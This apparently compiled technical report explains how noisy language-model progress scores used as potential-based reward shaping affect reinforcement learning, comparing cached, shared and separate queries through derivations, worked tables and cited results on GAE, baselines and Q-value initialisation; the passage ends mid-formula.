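# When noise in a language model's shaping rewards makes reinforcement learning slower than no shaping

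## What does it mean for a shaping signal to be unbiased but noisy?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to make a sequence of decisions. At each step the agent is in some state, such as a position in a maze or the view from a robot's camera. It takes an action, moves to a new state and receives a number, the reward. The rule it uses to pick actions is its policy. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2025) defines the goal as finding a policy that maximizes the expected sum of rewards.

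Many tasks give a reward only at the end. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (Müller and Kudenko, 2026) studies tasks with a reward of one for reaching a goal and zero for every other move. All failed attempts earn the same total, so the rewards give the agent no guidance until it reaches the goal by chance. Reward shaping adds rewards for apparent progress. Experts used to design these by hand, but a language model can now supply them. In *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (Hounwanou, Eze and Gaba, 2026), the model reads a subgoal and a short description of the state, then rates how close the agent is to completing that subgoal on a scale from 0 to 1.

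A language model can score the same state 0.6 on one query and 0.4 on the next. Hounwanou and colleagues ask separately whether an agent shaped by such scores still learns the right policy and whether it does so sooner than it would without them. The first question has a fairly clean mathematical answer, even when the scores vary. The second is harder because the variation makes each estimate the agent learns from less reliable, and an agent that needs more samples to average it out can end up learning more slowly than one with no shaping.

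### Returns, values and advantages

An episode is one attempt at the task, from a starting state to a terminal state or a time limit. The return from step t is the sum of the rewards from there on, with later rewards counting for less:

Gₜ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1, and the horizon H is the number of steps left in the episode. When γ is below 1, distant steps hardly matter. Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, put the effective cut-off at about 1/(1 − γ) steps, or 100 steps for γ = 0.99.

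The value of a state, V(s), is the return the agent can expect if it follows its policy from s. The action value, Q(s, a), is the return it can expect if it takes action a in s and then follows the policy. The advantage, A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s), is how much better the action is than the policy's average in that state.

Policy-gradient methods write the policy as a function with adjustable parameters θ, and move θ in the direction that raises the expected return. They estimate that direction from sampled episodes by averaging

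Σₜ Âₜ ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ),

where π(a | s) is the probability of action a in state s, ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ) is the change in θ that makes the chosen action more likely, and the weight Âₜ is an estimate of how good the action was. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) locates the central difficulty of these methods here: the gradient is easy to write down and hard to estimate with low variance.

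The bias of an estimate is the gap between its average over many repetitions and the true quantity. Its variance is the average squared distance of a single estimate from that average. Schulman and colleagues consider bias worse than variance, because more samples reduce variance, but a biased estimate can lead to a poor policy however many samples the agent collects. Averaging N independent estimates divides the variance by N, so an estimate with twice the variance needs twice the samples for the same precision.

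The simplest choice for the weight Âₜ is the return itself, but returns vary a great deal from episode to episode. Subtracting a baseline b(s), a number that depends on the state but not the action, can lower the variance of the gradient estimate without changing its average. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that the average stays the same because b(s)∇ log π(a | s) averages to zero over the policy's own actions. That average equals b(s) times the gradient of the summed action probabilities, which is zero because the probabilities always sum to one.

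The usual baseline is a critic, a learned estimate of V(s). A critic also makes it possible to judge an action before the episode is over, through the temporal-difference error

δₜ = rₜ + γV(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ),

which compares the critic's estimate before a move with the reward plus its estimate after the move. Generalized advantage estimation (GAE), the method of Schulman and colleagues, adds these errors up with shrinking weights:

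Âₜ = δₜ + (γλ)δₜ₊₁ + (γλ)²δₜ₊₂ + … = Σₗ (γλ)ˡ δₜ₊ₗ.

With λ = 0, only the first error remains, so the estimate has low variance but is biased whenever the critic is wrong. With λ = 1, the sum reduces to the return minus the critic's value, which gives an unbiased gradient with high variance. In the paper's experiments on balancing and simulated walking, values of λ between 0.9 and 0.99 usually worked best.

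### Why shaping with differences keeps the best policy

A potential function Φ(s) is a score for how promising a state is. The shaping reward for a move from s to s' is γΦ(s') − Φ(s), which the agent receives on top of the task reward. Over an episode that ends in state s_T, these rewards add up as follows:

γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀) + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … + γᵀ⁻¹[γΦ(s_T) − Φ(s_T₋₁)]

= [γΦ(s₁) + … + γᵀΦ(s_T)] − [Φ(s₀) + γΦ(s₁) + … + γᵀ⁻¹Φ(s_T₋₁)]

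= γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀).

Each intermediate potential is added to the return when the agent arrives in the state and subtracted when it leaves, so the two terms cancel, which is known as telescoping. If the terminal state has potential zero, only −Φ(s₀) remains, and no action can affect it. Shaping therefore lowers the return of every policy from that starting state by the same amount and doesn't change which policy is best.

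The same sum, started from any later state, gives the shaped task's action values, which equal Q(s, a) − Φ(s), as *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (2020) sets out. Shaping subtracts the same amount from the value of every action in a state, so their order does not change. The advantages stay exactly the same because Φ(s) cancels in Q − V. This requires a potential that depends only on the state. If the potential also depends on the action, the offset differs between actions, and the agent has to add it back before comparing them.

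Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved the result in 1999. In *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, Bahrpeyma (2026) restates it along with its converse, which is that no other form of shaping reward that depends on single moves is safe in every possible environment. Bahrpeyma also corrects a common misreading by noting that single moves around a loop can still earn positive shaping rewards. Telescoping only prevents a policy from raising its total by going round the loop.

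The potential must be zero wherever an episode stops, a condition that is easy to overlook. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives an example in which breaking this condition changes what the agent learns. From one state the agent can step to goal 1, with reward 0 and potential 1,000, or to goal 2, which is the better choice, with reward 100 and potential 10. Apart from the departure term, which both moves share, the shaped rewards are 1,000γ for goal 1 and 100 + 10γ for goal 2, so the agent learns to prefer goal 1 for any γ above 10/99. The condition also applies when an episode ends at a time limit, though the state where it ends can keep its ordinary potential in other episodes. When a language model supplies the potential by scoring progress, the designer must override its score at the end of the episode, because the model will naturally score a finished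 task close to 1.

Hounwanou and colleagues tested four potentials on a chain of three states with γ = 0.9. The best policy was the same under all four, even though the largest potential, with values 10 to 20 times the size of the task reward, lowered the value of the starting state from 0.9 to −5.05. A constant potential of 1 lowered it to 0.71. That drop of 0.19 equals 1 − γ², which means that the terminal state kept its potential of 1. This did not change the best policy because the chain had a single goal.

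### Cached, shared and separate queries

All of this treats Φ(s) as one fixed number per state. A sampled score is better described as

score = Φ(s) + ε,

where ε has mean zero and variance σ², and is independent from one query to the next. Φ(s) is now the average score the model would give the state over many queries, and σ² is the query noise. "Unbiased" has a narrow meaning here. The scores are right on average about Φ(s), and Φ(s) may itself be a poor guide to the task. A model that rates a dead end at 0.9 on every query has no query noise and gives bad advice.

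Using a single σ² for every state is an idealisation, because the noise in a bounded score cannot be equally large everywhere. A score between 0 and 1 can have a standard deviation of at most 0.5, and in a state where the average score is 0.95, the limit is about 0.22. A single σ² is still enough to show that the way of querying matters as much as the amount of noise.

Suppose an agent passes through states A, B and C and then reaches a goal with potential zero. The states' average scores are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, and γ is 0.9. Without noise, the three shaping rewards are 0.25, 0.22 and −0.80. Their discounted sum is 0.25 + 0.9 × 0.22 − 0.81 × 0.80 = −0.20, which equals −Φ(A), as expected. Noisy scores can be handled in three ways.

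- **Cached query.** The model scores each state once, and the program keeps that score for the whole of training. Say the scores are 0.3 for A, 0.4 for B and 0.9 for C.
- **Shared query.** Each visit to a state gets one fresh score, which serves both on arriving and on leaving. The first episode might bring 0.3, 0.4 and 0.9, and the second 0.1, 0.6 and 0.7.
- **Separate queries.** The model scores the state on arrival and again on departure. In the first episode B gets 0.4 and then 0.6, and C gets 0.7 and then 0.9. In the second, B gets 0.6 and then 0.4, and C gets 0.9 and then 0.7. To keep the comparison simple, A gets 0.3 both times.

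| Scheme | Episode | A to B | B to C | C to goal | Discounted sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cached | 1 and 2 | 0.06 | 0.41 | −0.90 | −0.300 |
| Shared | 1 | 0.06 | 0.41 | −0.90 | −0.300 |
| Shared | 2 | 0.44 | 0.03 | −0.70 | −0.100 |
| Separate | 1 | 0.06 | 0.03 | −0.90 | −0.642 |
| Separate | 2 | 0.24 | 0.41 | −0.70 | 0.042 |

The cached scores are wrong for all three states, but caching has turned the noise into a fixed error. The scores therefore form an ordinary potential function, and the 1999 theorem applies without change. For the simplest learners, which keep a table of action values, Bahrpeyma describes shaping with a fixed potential as exactly equivalent to starting the table at Φ(s) instead of zero, provided the agent chooses actions by differences in value. A cached error is then a wrong starting value, which the agent corrects through experience.

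Shared queries give a different sum in each episode, but always minus the score of the first state. The noise at B and C has cancelled exactly. Devlin and Kudenko (2012), in *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping*, proved the general result behind this. They let the potential depend on time as well as on the state, and define the shaping reward as γΦ(s', t') − Φ(s, t), where t and t' are the times at which the agent entered s and s'. If U is the return of some sequence of states and actions without shaping, the shaped return is

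Σⱼ γʲ[rⱼ + γΦ(sⱼ₊₁, tⱼ₊₁) − Φ(sⱼ, tⱼ)]

= U + Σⱼ≥₁ γʲΦ(sⱼ, tⱼ) − Σⱼ≥₁ γʲΦ(sⱼ, tⱼ) − Φ(s₀, t₀)

= U − Φ(s₀, t₀).

The two sums in the middle line contain the same terms because a state's potential is the same on arrival and on departure. Averaging over all sequences that can follow action a in state s gives a shaped action value of Q(s, a) − Φ(s, t). The offset Φ(s, t) again does not depend on the action.

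The proof doesn't require the potential to change smoothly or to converge, so it also covers shared queries if Φ(s, t) is set to Φ(s) + ε, with one draw of ε per visit. Devlin and Kudenko's experiments used the same arrangement, with potentials drawn at random each time the agent entered a state. Bahrpeyma lists three conditions for the theorem: the potentials must be bounded, the terminal potential must not depend on the preceding action, and the scores must exist when the agent makes its decisions. Scores between 0 and 1 meet the first condition, and a terminal potential of zero meets the second. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) allows potentials that depend on any variables, again provided the action doesn't influence the final potential term.

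Shaping is no longer equivalent to choosing starting values when the potential changes during training. Devlin and Kudenko show that when an agent moves into a state whose potential has changed, the update shifts the value of the action it took but not the values of the alternatives, so no initial table of values can reproduce the effect. Shared noise continues to affect updates throughout training.

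Separate queries break the exact cancellation. Write εₜ for the noise in the arrival score at step t and ε'ₜ for the noise in the departure score. The shaping rewards of an episode then add up to

−(score of s₀) + γ(ε₁ − ε'₁) + γ²(ε₂ − ε'₂) + … + γᵀ⁻¹(ε_T₋₁ − ε'_T₋₁).

This expression is derived here from the noise model, assuming that the noise is independent of the agent's actions. Every bracket has mean zero, so the sum telescopes on average. The two episodes in the table come to −0.642 and 0.042, with a mean of −0.300. Every policy's expected return still drops by Φ(s₀), so the best policy remains the best in expectation, but each extra state visited adds noise that doesn't cancel within a single episode's return.

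A program that calls the model wherever Φ appears in the formula will make separate queries, even if no one intended it. The algorithm of Hounwanou and colleagues evaluates the potential at both ends of every move. They estimate that this takes about two model calls per step, which led them to turn shaping off in their training runs. Storing each state's score on arrival and reusing it on departure would halve the calls and restore exact cancellation.

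Scores from separate queries telescope on average only if a state's arrival and departure scores have the same mean, and a small difference in the prompt can make the means differ. This happens in the same algorithm, which scores a newly reached state against the subgoal the agent was pursuing during the move. If the move completes that subgoal, the departure score for the same state refers to the next subgoal, so the two scores might be 1 and 0.1 even without noise. The difference acts as a bonus for finishing subgoals, which can change the best policy. The paper's invariance proof holds as long as the subgoal stays the same. To extend it across a switch, the arrival score would have to refer to the new subgoal.

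Replay buffers, which store past moves for reuse, carry a similar risk. Bahrpeyma distinguishes two ways of updating the stored rewards when the potential has changed. Recomputing both scores of a move with the current potential gives a valid shaping reward for that potential, but if only the arrival score is recomputed and the old departure score is kept, the rewards no longer telescope. Müller and Kudenko use a network trained on a vision-language model's preferences between pairs of images as the potential, and they recompute the shaping rewards in the buffer after each round of training.

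### The expected gradient, and where averaging fails

The noise leaves the best policy unchanged, and it also does not bias policy gradient updates. Schulman and colleagues prove that a weight Âₜ gives the correct expected gradient if it equals an unbiased estimate of Q(sₜ, aₜ) minus any quantity that depends only on the states and actions before aₜ.

Shaping noise enters the weight through the departure score for sₜ and through the scores of later states. The departure score enters with a minus sign, and its noise does not depend on the agent's action, so it acts as a baseline with a random component. Multiplied by ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ), it averages to zero, even if the noise has a nonzero mean. For the later scores, the zero mean is essential because the action affects which states the agent will visit. With zero mean, the noise averages out whichever states follow, and the estimate of Q stays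 unbiased. *PhysEDA* (2026), a paper on learning methods for chip design, similarly observes that a noise-free potential unrelated to the task's return adds variance but no bias.

For a given critic, the average GAE estimate is the same as with a noiseless potential, because GAE is a weighted sum of rewards and critic values and the noise is added to each reward. The estimate still includes any bias that the critic's errors cause when λ is below 1. This holds only if the critic has not already been fitted to the same noise. Schulman and colleagues compute the advantages with the old critic and update it afterwards, because the opposite order introduces bias even without noisy scores.

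The argument depends on the algorithm adding the noisy numbers. It fails if the algorithm applies an operation to them that does not commute with averaging, and three common operations do not.

Taking the maximum of several noisy estimates can introduce bias even when each estimate is unbiased. Q-learning, the method in Devlin and Kudenko's experiments, does this when it updates each action value towards the reward plus the discounted highest estimate in the next state. Suppose two actions are both worth 0.5 and each estimate is independently off by 0.1, up or down with equal probability. The higher estimate is 0.6 in three cases out of four and 0.4 in the fourth, so it averages 0.55 rather than 0.5.

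Whether clipping can change the best policy depends on when it happens. Hounwanou and colleagues clip each score to the range from 0 to 1, so a state whose raw scores are 0.85 and 1.05 equally often averages 0.925 instead of 0.95. This changes Φ(s) but leaves it a function of the state, so the best policy stays the same. Clipping the shaping reward after subtracting the potentials can change the best policy. If the reward for a pointless move is 0.1 or −0.1 with equal probability and the program sets negative values to 0, the agent earns an average of 0.05 per pointless move.

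Finally, normalisation divides the advantages in a batch by their standard deviation. Noise in the scores increases that standard deviation, which shrinks the part of the update that comes from the task.

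## Where does the speed-up from shaping come from?

Shaping does not always speed up learning, even without noise to cancel the gain. The 1999 theorem guarantees that shaping with a noise-free potential keeps the best policy, but not that the agent finds that policy sooner. In a gridworld test in *RECREG* (2026), a paper on safe reinforcement learning, potential-based shaping made learning worse. One algorithm settled on a suboptimal policy, and another fell back on the safest possible behaviour and earned no reward.

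A noiseless potential can speed up learning by serving as a baseline for the returns, by giving value estimates a better starting point, or by letting the agent judge its actions over a shorter horizon. The first two benefits fade as the critic learns. The third can last longer, but the shorter horizon introduces bias.

### A baseline that needs no training

Gupta, Chandak and colleagues (2023), in *Behavior Alignment via Reward Function Optimization*, worked out what shaping does to a policy gradient. If the terminal potential is zero, the shaped return from step t telescopes to Gₜ − Φ(sₜ), so the gradient estimate becomes

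Σₜ [Gₜ − Φ(sₜ)] ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ).

The potential now acts as a baseline, so it leaves the expected gradient unchanged. *Beyond Imitation* (2025), a paper on learning rewards from demonstrations, reaches the same result for γ = 1 and notes the practical advantage of not having to fit a critic for this baseline.

A baseline can raise the variance as well as lower it. Gupta and colleagues show this for an episode of a single step and a policy with a single parameter θ. Write ψ for the derivative of log π(a | s) with respect to θ. The unshaped estimate is ψr, the shaped one is ψ(r − Φ), and

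Var[ψ(r − Φ)] = E[ψ²(r − Φ)²] − (E[ψ(r − Φ)])²

= E[ψ²r²] + E[ψ²(Φ² − 2Φr)] − (E[ψr])²

= Var[ψr] + E[ψ²(Φ² − 2Φr)].

The second line follows because ψΦ averages to zero. The final term is the change in variance due to shaping, and it is positive whenever the potential is more than twice the reward of every action.

Suppose the policy picks each of two actions half the time. The first earns 0.4 and has ψ = 0.5, and the second earns 0.2 and has ψ = −0.5. The table gives the change in θ from each action.

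| Potential | After the better action | After the worse action | Average | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no shaping) | 0.20 | −0.10 | 0.05 | 0.0225 |
| 0.3 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 |
| 0.6 | −0.10 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.0225 |
| 0.9 | −0.25 | 0.35 | 0.05 | 0.0900 |

With a potential of 0.3, each sample gives the correct update. With a potential of 0.9, both actions look like failures, so every update makes the action just taken less likely. The updates still average 0.05, but the agent needs four times as many samples as it would without shaping to estimate that average equally well, even though the potential has no noise.

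The best potential here is the average reward weighted by ψ², and the break-even point is twice that average. *Variance Reduction for Score Functions Using Optimal Baselines* (Keane and Gao, 2022) derives a general formula for the best baseline. For a single step, the formula reduces to the same weighted average. The paper also shows that the ordinary value function is the best baseline if ψ² is the same for every action, as it is in the table.

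A natural choice of potential is the optimal value function V*, the return that the best policy would earn from each state. Gupta and colleagues warn that V* may be far too optimistic for a mediocre early policy. For example, if the best policy always reaches a goal worth 1 from some state, and we ignore discounting, then Φ = 1 there. The agent again chooses between two actions with equal probability. Early in training it often makes mistakes later in the episode, and it reaches the goal 30% of the time after the first action and 10% after the second. With the return in place of r, the formula gives this step a variance of 0.0475 without shaping and 0.1975 with it. Later in training, when the success rates have risen to 90% and 70%, the variance is 0.1975 without shaping and 0.0475 with it. The same potential therefore gives a noise-free gain g, the unshaped variance divided by the shaped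 one, of 0.24 early in training and 4.2 later.

The early loss in this example comes from the blunders after the step. A weak policy at the step itself need not cause a loss. If a single choice settles the outcome and the agent chooses correctly 10% of the time, a standard two-action policy has a ψ of 0.9 for the correct action and −0.1 for the wrong one. The rare correct action dominates the weighted average, which is 0.9 even though the average reward is only 0.1. A potential of 1 is therefore close to ideal and cuts the variance from 0.0729 to 0.0009. So V* is a poor baseline mainly in long tasks, where later mistakes are likely to undo a good action.

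### A head start for value estimates

Q-learning has no policy gradient, so shaping helps it by acting as a change to its starting values, as mentioned earlier. Wiewiora proves this equivalence in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (2011, first released in 2003) by comparing two Q-learners that go through the same sequence of moves. The first starts from action values Q₀(s, a) and receives shaping rewards as well as the task reward, while the second starts from Q₀(s, a) + Φ(s) and receives only the task reward.

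Write ΔQ for the total change in an entry since the start, and suppose that the two learners have made the same changes so far. Each learner now corrects its entry in proportion to an error. For the shaped learner the error is

r + γΦ(s') − Φ(s) + γ maxₐ' [Q₀(s', a') + ΔQ(s', a')] − Q₀(s, a) − ΔQ(s, a),

and for the other learner it is

r + γ maxₐ' [Q₀(s', a') + Φ(s') + ΔQ(s', a')] − Q₀(s, a) − Φ(s) − ΔQ(s, a).

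Φ(s') is the same for every action a', so it can move outside the maximum, and the two errors are equal. Both learners start with ΔQ = 0, so by induction they make the same changes at every step. Their tables always differ by Φ(s), which doesn't affect an agent that chooses actions by differences in value.

*Automatic Reward Shaping from Confounded Offline Data* (2025) cites work on agents that usually take the action with the highest estimated value and occasionally take a random one. How fast these agents learn depends on how optimistic their starting values are compared with the potential. Any benefit from the starting values also fades with each update. With a learning rate of 0.1, each update keeps 90% of the old value, so after 22 updates the starting value has a direct weight of less than 10%.

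The same argument carries over to methods with a critic. If V is a critic for the original task and V − Φ is the critic for the shaped one, the shaped temporal-difference error is

r + γΦ(s') − Φ(s) + γ[V(s') − Φ(s')] − [V(s) − Φ(s)] = r + γV(s') − V(s),

which is the unshaped error. *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* (2026), a paper on navigation with a limited view, notes that the GAE estimates are then equal too. An appendix to *PROMPTMINER* (2025) proves that the updates of proximal policy optimization (PPO), a widely used policy-gradient method, are identical as well. A critic that starts at zero on the shaped task is therefore in the same position as a critic that starts at Φ on the original task.

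With a neural network as critic, the equivalence is less exact, because V − Φ may be easier or harder for the network to represent than V. Wiewiora suggests that shaping could help an agent with a restricted representation of the state. If Φ is close to V, the network only has to fit the small difference V − Φ, and that advantage could outlast the head start.

### How starting values steer exploration

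A head start matters most before the agent first reaches the goal. Wiewiora cites results showing that an agent searching for a goal region can take time exponential in the number of states and actions if its action values start too low. In deterministic environments, optimistic starting values make this time polynomial, because each action the agent tries turns out worse than expected, so it moves on to actions it has not tried.

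*Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) shows how much the speed-up from shaping can depend on the first success. It analyses a shaping reward that the algorithm learns during training, in a task whose size depends on two numbers, n₁ and n₂. With the task reward alone, the algorithm needs at least 2^n₁ − 1 samples in expectation. An exploration bonus reduces this to n₁(n₁ + n₂ + 2), and the bonus and shaping together reduce it to at most n₁ + n₂ + 2. For n₁ = n₂ = 20, these figures are about a million, 840 and 42. The learned shaping reward becomes informative only after one successful attempt, so the algorithm needs some other help to succeed the first time. A language model can score states before any success, which is a large part of its appeal as a source of potentials.

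Whether the agent follows those scores depends on numbers that have nothing to do with their quality. Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, consider a Q-learner whose action values all start at Q₀. The first time it tries an action, the value of that action rises if

r + γΦ(s') − Φ(s) > (1 − γ)Q₀,

and falls if the left side is smaller. An agent that mostly picks the highest value will repeat the action in the first case and avoid it in the second. For shaping to guide exploration, moves to a higher potential should pass this test and other moves should fail it.

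Shaping can reinforce useless actions if the initial Q-values don't suit the potential. With γ = 0.95, Q₀ = −1 and no task reward, any shaping reward above −0.05 raises an action's value. An action that leaves the agent at a potential of 0.5 earns −0.025, so its value rises and the agent repeats a useless move. In a 25-by-25 gridworld, Müller and Kudenko used the optimal value function V* as the potential, which makes the shaped reward zero for every optimal action and negative for every other. Agents whose Q-values started at −1 or 1 still had not converged after 100,000 steps. Agents that started at zero converged fast but took much longer to become stable, because an untried action had the same value as an optimal one. Slightly pessimistic starting values removed this problem.

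Rescaling the potential cannot fix such a mismatch. An action's value must rise when the action reaches the goal and fall when it ends anywhere else, so the potential must stay within a range as wide as the difference between the goal reward and the ordinary reward. With a goal reward of 1, no other rewards and Q₀ = 0, that range is 0 to 1, which is also the usual range of a language model's progress score.

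Müller and Kudenko instead add a constant, b/(γ − 1), to the potential of every non-terminal state. This raises the reward of every move by b, except for moves that end the episode, without changing how the potential ranks those states. Setting b = (1 − γ)Q₀ − r makes the test depend only on the potential. In a gridworld with a reward only at the goal, they tried several combinations of b and Q₀, and only those that fit this formula reached the optimal policy within 250,000 steps. In Mountain Car, where a deep Q-network has to rock a car out of a valley and receives a reward of −1 per step, b = 1 gave the best policies, as the formula predicts for starting values near zero.

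The shift has a drawback at the end of an episode. In a gridworld with a reward of −1 per step, γ = 0.95 and Q₀ = 0, the formula gives b = 1, so every non-terminal potential drops by 20. If the original potentials lie between 0 and 1, the last move of any episode then earns at least 18, even if the episode ended only because it ran out of time. Some runs in this setting converged very quickly, but in others the agent kept returning to where an earlier episode had been cut off.

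Discounting can also make the shaping reward negative when the potential rises in small steps. At γ = 0.95, a move from 0.50 to 0.52 earns 0.95 × 0.52 − 0.50 = −0.006. The reward is positive only if the potential rises by more than (1 − γ)/γ times its current value, so the agent needs larger improvements as it gets closer to the goal. With negative potentials, small steps backwards earn positive rewards. *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* gives an example with γ = 0.99 and a potential equal to minus the scaled distance to the goal, in which standing still earns a small bonus. Adding 1 to that potential turns the bonus into a penalty of up to 0.01 per step.

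### A shorter horizon

An action's effects can take many steps to show up in the rewards, and the randomness of all those steps enters the return. Schulman and colleagues describe generalized advantage estimation (GAE) as using shaping to shorten this delay. If the potential Φ is the critic's value estimate V, each shaped reward is a temporal-difference error, so GAE is the return of the shaped task discounted more steeply, by γλ instead of γ. For γ = 0.99 and λ = 0.95, the effective horizon shrinks from 100 steps to about 17.

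To see when the steeper discount is safe, they define a response function,

χ(l) = E[rₜ₊ₗ | sₜ, aₜ] − E[rₜ₊ₗ | sₜ],

which measures how much the choice of action aₜ changes the expected reward l steps later. The advantage is the discounted sum of these responses. If V is the true value function, the shaped rewards respond to the action only at l = 0, because V(sₜ₊₁) already contains everything the action will bring about later. Cutting off the later terms then removes noise and loses nothing. If V is wrong, some of the response remains in the later terms, and cutting them off causes bias.

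Using a critic's values in place of distant rewards, as GAE does, can speed up learning much more than using the critic only as a baseline. Keane and Gao measured the variance of the policy gradient for 12 policies saved at different stages of training on each of two simulated tasks, Bipedal Walker and Lunar Lander. Using the critic only as a baseline lowered the variance, but replacing distant rewards with its values lowered it far more.

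An external potential can take the critic's place. Cheng, Kolobov and Swaminathan (2021), in *Heuristic-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, start from a heuristic h(s), a guess at the optimal value of each state, and have the agent solve an altered task with

reward r + (1 − λ)γh(s') and discount λγ.

At λ = 1, the agent trains on the original task. At λ = 0, it looks only one step ahead and uses the heuristic to estimate the rewards after that. The method usually starts with a smaller λ and raises it during training, so that the agent relies on the heuristic early and on its own experience later.

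Their main theorem splits the shortfall of the learned policy into two parts. One part, the regret, arises because the agent has not fully solved the altered task, and a shorter horizon makes it easier to reduce. The other, the bias, arises because the altered task is not the original one. If h is within ε of the optimal values, up to a constant, then the bias is at most

ε(1 − λγ)²/(1 − γ)².

For γ = 0.99, this bound is about 35ε at λ = 0.95 and 10,000ε at λ = 0. These are worst-case values, but they show how quickly the heuristic's errors can start to matter as the horizon shrinks. Adding a constant to h changes neither part, although it can decide the outcome of a Q-learner's early exploration.

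In a ten-state example, the heuristic's ordering of the states mattered more than its accuracy. Cheng and colleagues built one heuristic from the values of a random policy and another from those of a short-sighted policy. The random policy earned less from the starting state than the short-sighted one, but its values rose and fell across the states in the same pattern as the optimal policy's values. At λ = 0.5, the agent found the best policy with the random policy's heuristic but not with the short-sighted policy's.

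Ordinary shaping turns out to contain the same mechanism. Suppose that an algorithm applies GAE to shaped rewards while its critic is still zero everywhere. Collecting the terms for each state, with a terminal potential of zero, gives

Âₜ = Σₗ (γλ)ˡ [rₜ₊ₗ + (1 − λ)γΦ(sₜ₊ₗ₊₁)] − Φ(sₜ).

I derived this rearrangement for this report, but it agrees with Cheng and colleagues, who observed that their altered task is equivalent, up to a shaping term, to a shaped task with discount λγ. The square brackets contain their reward with h = Φ, and −Φ(sₜ) is a baseline. Early in training, λ therefore controls how far the potential guides the policy.

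At λ = 1, the potential does not guide the policy at all. In the earlier example with γ = 0.9, states A, B and C have potentials of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. Suppose an agent in B moves either forward to C or back to A, then fails to reach the goal either way. With full returns (λ = 1), both moves get the weight −Φ(B) = −0.5, so a failed episode does not show which move was better. With λ = 0, the move to C gets 0.9 × 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.22 and the move to A gets 0.9 × 0.2 − 0.5 = −0.32. The agent can learn from failure, but only because the estimate relies on the potential to predict what will happen next. If the potential ranks A and C in the wrong order, the agent learns to prefer the worse move until the critic corrects the error.

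Cheng and colleagues also compared ordinary shaping with horizon shortening in experiments. Their base algorithm for simulated robots was soft actor-critic, which learns from stored experience. Over 30 random seeds per condition, adding potential-based shaping gave worse results than the original reward alone. On a reaching task with sparse rewards, both versions did poorly, while the version with the same heuristic and a shorter horizon converged much faster. Cheng and colleagues suggest that ordinary shaping did poorly because it changed the scale of the rewards, to which the algorithm is sensitive, and because it did not shorten the horizon. On Hopper, a one-legged robot, a nearly constant λ of about 0.95 worked best and performance dropped above 0.98, which supports the second reason.

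### What remains once the critic has learned

With λ = 1, the advantage estimate in a shaped task is the shaped return Gₜ − Φ(sₜ) minus the critic's value. Once the critic has learned V − Φ, the potential cancels and the estimate is Gₜ − V(sₜ), the same as without shaping. The noise-free gain g is then 1, so even a perfect potential saves no samples. For λ below 1, the shaped and unshaped estimates are also equal once the critic has fitted the shaped task.

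A real critic always has some error, but with full returns there is little to gain from removing it. In the earlier example with success rates of 30% and 10%, the best baseline is 0.2, which gives a variance of 0.0375. A critic that is off by 0.1 raises the variance to 0.0400, so a potential that removed the whole error would reduce the variance by about 6%. Keane and Gao found similarly small effects when they added an estimate of the optimal baseline to GAE. The variance fell modestly on Lunar Lander and did not fall significantly on Bipedal Walker.

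They also found that variance does not reliably predict learning speed. In full training runs on Lunar Lander, three versions of PPO had almost the same gradient variance but different learning curves, and a fourth had much higher variance but learned at a similar rate. In practice, PPO also often normalises the rewards, and shaping changes their scale, so the equivalence is no longer exact. A gain of exactly 1 therefore applies to the advantage estimates, while the gain over a whole training run can be higher or lower.

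Noise in the scores does not fade in the same way. If the program requests a fresh score at each visit, the critic cannot predict that score's error from the state, however long it trains. With full returns and shared queries, the noise in the departure score adds σ²E[ψ²] to the variance of a step's contribution to the gradient, and separate queries add more. When g is 1, shaping does not reduce the variance to offset this, so with a well-fitted critic any such noise increases the variance overall. Caching the scores avoids this increase, because each score's error is then fixed and the critic learns it along with the rest of the potential.

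## How much variance does the noise add to returns and advantages?

The noise multiplier c is the variance that noisy scores add to a return or advantage estimate, divided by the variance of the query noise, σ². It depends on how the program queries the model. With σ = 0.1, a multiplier of 1 adds a variance of 0.01, and a multiplier of 100 adds a variance of 1. For comparison, a reward that is either 0 or 1 has a variance of at most 0.25.

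This report derives the formulas for c below from the noise model. They assume that the noise has the same variance in every state and is independent across queries and of the agent's actions. They also assume that the terminal potential is exactly zero and that the critic stays fixed while the advantages are computed.

### Full returns

Take an agent with H steps left, number the current step 0 and write ε and ε', as before, for the noise in arrival and departure scores. The noise in the return is then

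N = −ε'₀ + γ(ε₁ − ε'₁) + γ²(ε₂ − ε'₂) + … + γᴴ⁻¹(ε_H₋₁ − ε'_H₋₁).

With shared queries every bracket is zero and only −ε₀ remains, so c = 1, whatever the discount factor and however long the episode.

In the earlier two-action example, a potential of 0.3 removed all the variance from the gradient. If the model's scores for that state have a standard deviation of 0.1, the noise adds a variance of σ²E[ψ²] = 0.01 × 0.25 = 0.0025, which is one ninth of the 0.0225 without shaping.

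With separate queries the brackets don't vanish. Each contains two independent errors and has variance 2σ², so

c = 1 + 2(γ² + γ⁴ + … + γ^(2(H−1))) = 2(1 − γ^(2H))/(1 − γ²) − 1.

The earlier chain of states A, B and C has three moves and γ = 0.9, so c = 1 + 2 × 0.81 + 2 × 0.656 = 3.93. If σ is 0.1, a second query per state doubles the standard deviation of the noise in the return from A even on this short chain, from 0.10 with shared queries to 0.20.

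Without discounting (γ = 1), the formula reduces to c = 2H − 1, so the noise grows with every step that remains. With discounting, it levels off at

c = (1 + γ²)/(1 − γ²),

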